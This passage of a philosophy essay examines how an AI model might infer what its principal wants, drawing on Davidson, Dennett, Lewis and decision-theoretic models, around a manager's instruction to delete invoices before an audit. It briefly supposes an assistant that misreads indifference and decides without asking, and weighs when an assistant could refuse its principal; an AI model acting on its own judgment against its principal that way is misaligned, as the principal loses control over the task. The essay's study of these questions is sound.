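Davidson, in *Mental Events*, compares this kind of consistency with a rule for measuring length. If rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than rod C, then A must be longer than C. Without this rule nobody could assign lengths to rods, so it is part of the idea of length. He thinks some consistency is likewise part of the idea of having beliefs and desires, so crediting people with it isn't generous. An interpreter needs it even to accuse someone of a mistake. For example, the instruction about the invoices is puzzling only because the manager's other messages make sense.

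This is a good argument against treating anyone as totally irrational, but it supports much less than the usual models assume. Davidson says that rationality comes in degrees, and that the less rational someone is, the less precisely an interpreter can say what has gone wrong. He also thinks that real people come close to what decision theory requires, but that is a separate claim, and the argument doesn't show that people follow the Boltzmann rule or have any particular value of β.

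The argument may also count against Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which a person wants the opposite of everything they pursue. Lewis holds that Karl's beliefs and desires must mostly give him good reasons for what he does, and that this requirement helps define the words "belief" and "desire". Saying that Karl desires the opposite of everything he pursues would then misuse the word "desire". Chalmers describes a similar condition in current theories of mental content, under which a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. If this is right, the rationality assumption comes from the meaning of "desire", not from watching Karl or from a moral view about him.

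### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) presents the assumption of rationality as a way of making predictions. To predict what an alarm clock will do, one can study its parts and apply physics, or assume that it will work as designed and ring at the set time. To predict what a person will do, one can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the person as a rational agent, working out what they ought to want and what they ought to believe given what they have been exposed to, and predicting that they will act accordingly.

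Dennett's observer begins by assuming that people are perfectly rational and revises downwards when the facts require it. The observer also assumes by default that people have desires such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Attributing a false belief or a self-destructive desire requires a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, the manager might wrongly think that the accountant has copies, and the explanation might be that a reliable colleague said so.

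This method uses the word "ought" throughout, but not necessarily in a moral sense. Dennett applies the method to clams, chess computers and thermostats, and nobody thinks a thermostat has a duty to believe that the room is warm. He judges the strategy by whether its predictions come true, and says that astrology would deserve the same interest if it worked. According to *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and demanding a precise definition for every possible situation can ruin them. There may therefore be no exact answer to what the manager "really" wants.

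Dennett also points out that language can make desires look more precise than they were. In his example, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. People often have to name something more specific than they had in mind, and then acquire an interest in getting exactly that. An assistant that asks a clarifying question may therefore partly create the preference it records.

### Consistency, true beliefs and good values

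In *Mental Events*, Davidson says an interpreter should look for a theory that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. Each of these three requirements brings in more of the interpreter's own views.

Assuming that people are consistent involves the least value judgment. Decision theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another but doesn't rule out any single preference, so a manager who consistently wants to lose the invoices meets the requirement.

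Requiring true beliefs means requiring beliefs that the interpreter thinks are true. Lewis softens this requirement to allow for Karl's history. An interpreter shouldn't credit Karl with knowledge he had no chance to acquire, and should expect him to make the errors the interpreter would have made in his place. Lewis treats values similarly. A single set of basic values should produce roughly the interpreter's desires when combined with the interpreter's beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs. The match is only rough because Karl's upbringing may have taught him, for instance, to like raw eel.

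Lewis expects the objection that all this relies on the interpreter's opinion of what Karl ought to think, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good reply to anyone who wants an interpreter with no standpoint. But an interpreter can hold an opinion and still think it quite likely that Karl disagrees, and Lewis's reply doesn't establish how likely that is.

The requirement that people have good values is the hardest to defend. Davidson argues that an interpreter must match other people's values with its own, though only closely enough to make sense of the remaining differences. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument but finds that it supports agreement only on a limited range of basic values. Harry can prefer ice cream and Andy pickled eels without disagreeing about what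 either should eat. Lillehammer adds that Davidson places fairness, justice and social welfare far from the values needed to make sense of someone. The theory therefore gives an assistant no reason to assume that a stranger shares its views about honesty towards auditors.

The three kinds of charity can also conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the instruction the assistant gives a probability of 0.90 to the manager wanting the invoices kept, 0.08 to the manager wrongly thinking that copies exist, and 0.02 to the manager wanting to hide them. The first kind of manager would send the message by a slip with probability 0.02, while the second and third would send it with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.018, 0.024 and 0.018. The table shows the resulting posteriors and how they change if the assistant refuses to consider one of the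 failings.

| What the assistant assumes about the manager | Typed the wrong year | Wrongly thinks copies exist | Wants to hide the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three failings is possible | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Doesn't make slips | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Has no false beliefs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Has no bad aims | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |

Assuming that the manager typed carefully or had true beliefs makes dishonesty more likely. If the assistant rules out careless typing, false beliefs and dishonesty, it has no explanation left. It can't simply be charitable, because being charitable in one respect means being more suspicious in another.

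The top row could be purely descriptive, since slips, false beliefs and fraud all occur at rates that somebody could estimate. The other rows are harder to defend as descriptions, because each excludes some failing no matter how common it is. A designer might still choose the last row because they think an assistant shouldn't suspect its principal of fraud without strong evidence, which is a view about what the principal is owed.

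### Looking for the rational person inside

Economists meet a version of this problem when people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. One response is to treat this as an error and "purify" the preferences by working out what people would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose coherent preferences are hidden by faulty psychology. They argue that there is no psychological evidence for such an agent.

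Suppose a manager can archive or delete old files, and archives 80% of the time when the menu lists "archive" first but only 30% of the time when it lists "delete" first. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a bonus for whichever option is listed first fits these figures exactly if archiving is worth 0.27 more than deleting and the bonus is 1.12. A purifier would discard the bonus and report that the manager truly prefers archiving. But the same calculation would produce a "true" preference for anyone, even a manager who has never had a view and clicks on whatever catches their eye.

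Anyone purifying preferences also has to decide which influences on a choice to discard, as in Armstrong's variations on the anchoring experiment. *Full-Stack Alignment* makes this objection to several ways of correcting preferences. Some economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others ask what people would want with full information. In each case someone has to decide which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information, and they can't get the answer from a ranking of options.

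Defenders of purification answer that it doesn't need an inner agent. To correct a mistake, they only need to ask what the whole person would choose after noticing it. A manager who discovers that they typed the wrong year will usually say so immediately, which is enough evidence that it was a mistake.

I find no flaw in this answer where people recognise their own errors, as they usually do with slips and false beliefs.

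The answer is weaker for the menu. The manager, when told about the effect of the order, may not know which option they prefer, or may settle on one because somebody asked. In either case, a purifier should report that there is no preference to find.

### People who aren't maximising anything

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues more broadly criticise the view that people approximately maximise expected utility. Many everyday decisions are too complicated to solve exactly, so people use rules of thumb and settle for good enough options. A designer who adds a list of known biases to the model might omit important ones, and learning the biases from behaviour faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. These models narrow down which mistakes to expect, though they still assume that people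 are rational about how they use their effort.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent how much people value things. Suppose a manager has to decide what to do with a dead colleague's private notes. Loyalty favours keeping them and privacy favours deleting them, and over several such cases the manager does each half the time. A Boltzmann model fits this by giving the two options equal value. But if they really were equal, saving a few dollars on storage should make deletion the better choice, and that wouldn't sway a manager torn between loyalty and privacy. An assistant using the model would conclude that the manager doesn't mind either way and might decide without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that leave some pairs of options unranked, which would avoid this error.

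Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A manager who hides invoices efficiently meets its standard perfectly, so calling someone rational in this sense does not imply approval. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they cover many topics briefly and don't aim to prove any one thesis decisively. Their argument is strongest against using one simple model everywhere, and it allows for using such a model in narrow tasks where people are willing to rate everything on one scale.

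*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (March 2026) goes further. It proposes that people mostly act by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and that they learn the answers from their culture. On this view, weighing the consequences of each option is one procedure that some communities teach and enforce. Economists, for example, reject papers that break its rules, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

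The paper's best example is research on bow making among the Hadza. Expert makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow, and most people in the study explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them. Their bows work very well, so an observer could model the makers as solving an engineering problem. That model may predict the next bow well enough. But an assistant that inferred a desire for the best possible bow might suggest changes to the design that the maker would regard as wrong.

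Similarly, perhaps everyone in the office clears out old invoices in December, and the manager is following the routine without connecting it to the audit. A model that explains actions only by goals would have to treat this as a slip or as a wish to get rid of the invoices.

Some of the paper's other arguments are less convincing. It objects that methods for inferring a fixed reward function can't handle someone who moves from rock to electronic music, but Baker and colleagues' maze experiments already included a model whose goals could change. It also claims to be simpler than rational-choice theory because it needs only one mechanism, but that mechanism has to contain everything a person has absorbed from their culture. Even if rationality is a social norm, an interpreter can describe someone as following it without judging them, just as they can describe someone's grammar. The description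 becomes a judgment when the interpreter treats every departure from the norm as a mistake to correct.

### Principles that need interpreting

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that designers can't fully settle such cases with a written principle. The argument draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. A general principle leaves open which facts matter in a particular case and how to weigh it against other principles. "Follow instructions" favours deleting the invoices, while "serve the person's goals" probably favours keeping them. A third principle that ranked these two would also need interpreting.

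Razeghi relies partly on work by Buyl and colleagues, who examined the comparisons between answers that developers use in training. In some comparisons all the relevant principles favour the same answer, but in a large share they conflict or favour neither, so the labeller has to use discretion. The label shows which answer was chosen but not why. Razeghi wants people to be able to review this discretion, as they can review a judge's written reasons.

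Testing a model on prepared answers may not show how it uses its own discretion, because the model may ask, refuse or delete in ways the prepared answers don't include. Razeghi limits the gap between the failure rate in the prepared answers and the model's own failure rate using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. If 2% of the prepared answers are failures and the distance is 0.3, the model's own failure rate could be as high as 32%.

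The argument shows that applying a principle takes judgment, but not that the judgment is always about values. The assistant has to decide whether "last year's invoices" means the calendar year or the financial year, but the correct reading depends on how people in the office use the phrase.

### The case that nothing is smuggled in

The best defence of Bayesian interpreters makes four claims, and the invoices are a fair test of each.

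One view is that the assumptions are only tools for prediction. Dennett's thermostat example supports this, as does the top row of the table, which could be an accurate forecast without judging anyone. But as Christiano argued, a forecast doesn't identify the mistake. To conclude that the assistant shouldn't help a manager who wrongly thinks that copies exist, the interpreter has to treat the wish to pass the audit as the real goal and the wish to delete as an error.

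**Evidence can revise the assumptions.** Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats charity as a preliminary step towards a provisional translation of what people say. Later evidence can show that they are irrational. The assistant could likewise check how often the manager mistypes dates, or find an email in which the accountant promises to keep copies. Measured priors would help too. However, Davidson thinks that an ideal of rationality guides every revision, so evidence can change what an interpreter thinks of the manager without testing the ideal. The evidence may also come too late. Herd's point that an assistant can tolerate errors doesn't apply to the only copies of the invoices.

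**The standard is the principal's own, on reflection.** This is a strong reply to the charge of paternalism. If a manager asks an assistant to delete invoices, wrongly thinking that copies exist, the assistant can call the deletion a mistake because the manager would call it one on learning the truth. The reply is less clear when the manager wants to hide the invoices from auditors. The manager might be ashamed after a night's sleep, or might have thought about it for weeks and still want to go ahead. The designer has to choose how much reflection counts, and with what information. If the manager would stand by the plan after any amount of reflection, this standard gives the assistant no reason to refuse, and a refusal would have to rest on what the manager owes the auditors.

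**Working out what a person meant is a narrower task than working out what is good for them.** Davidson separates three intentions behind any remark. Someone who tells Ellen "This pig is fat" intends the words to have their literal meaning, intends to make an assertion, and intends to get Ellen to buy the pig. An interpreter can usually work out the first two without deciding whether Ellen should buy the pig or whether selling it would be good for the speaker.

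In the invoice example, the narrow reading is the least likely to involve value judgments, but it is also the least useful. If the manager mistakenly thinks that copies exist, an assistant that deletes the files understands the words perfectly but ruins the audit the manager was preparing for. To avoid this, the assistant has to consider the purpose of the request, which requires the most assumptions about the manager.

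The assistant could instead reply that these are the only copies and that the auditors need them on Friday, then ask whether to delete them anyway. This works whether the manager mistyped the year or was wrong about the copies, so the assistant needn't decide which happened. The assistant does assume that the manager would rather answer a question than lose the files. If the manager says yes, the assistant has a much better idea of what the manager meant, but it still has to decide whether to delete the files.
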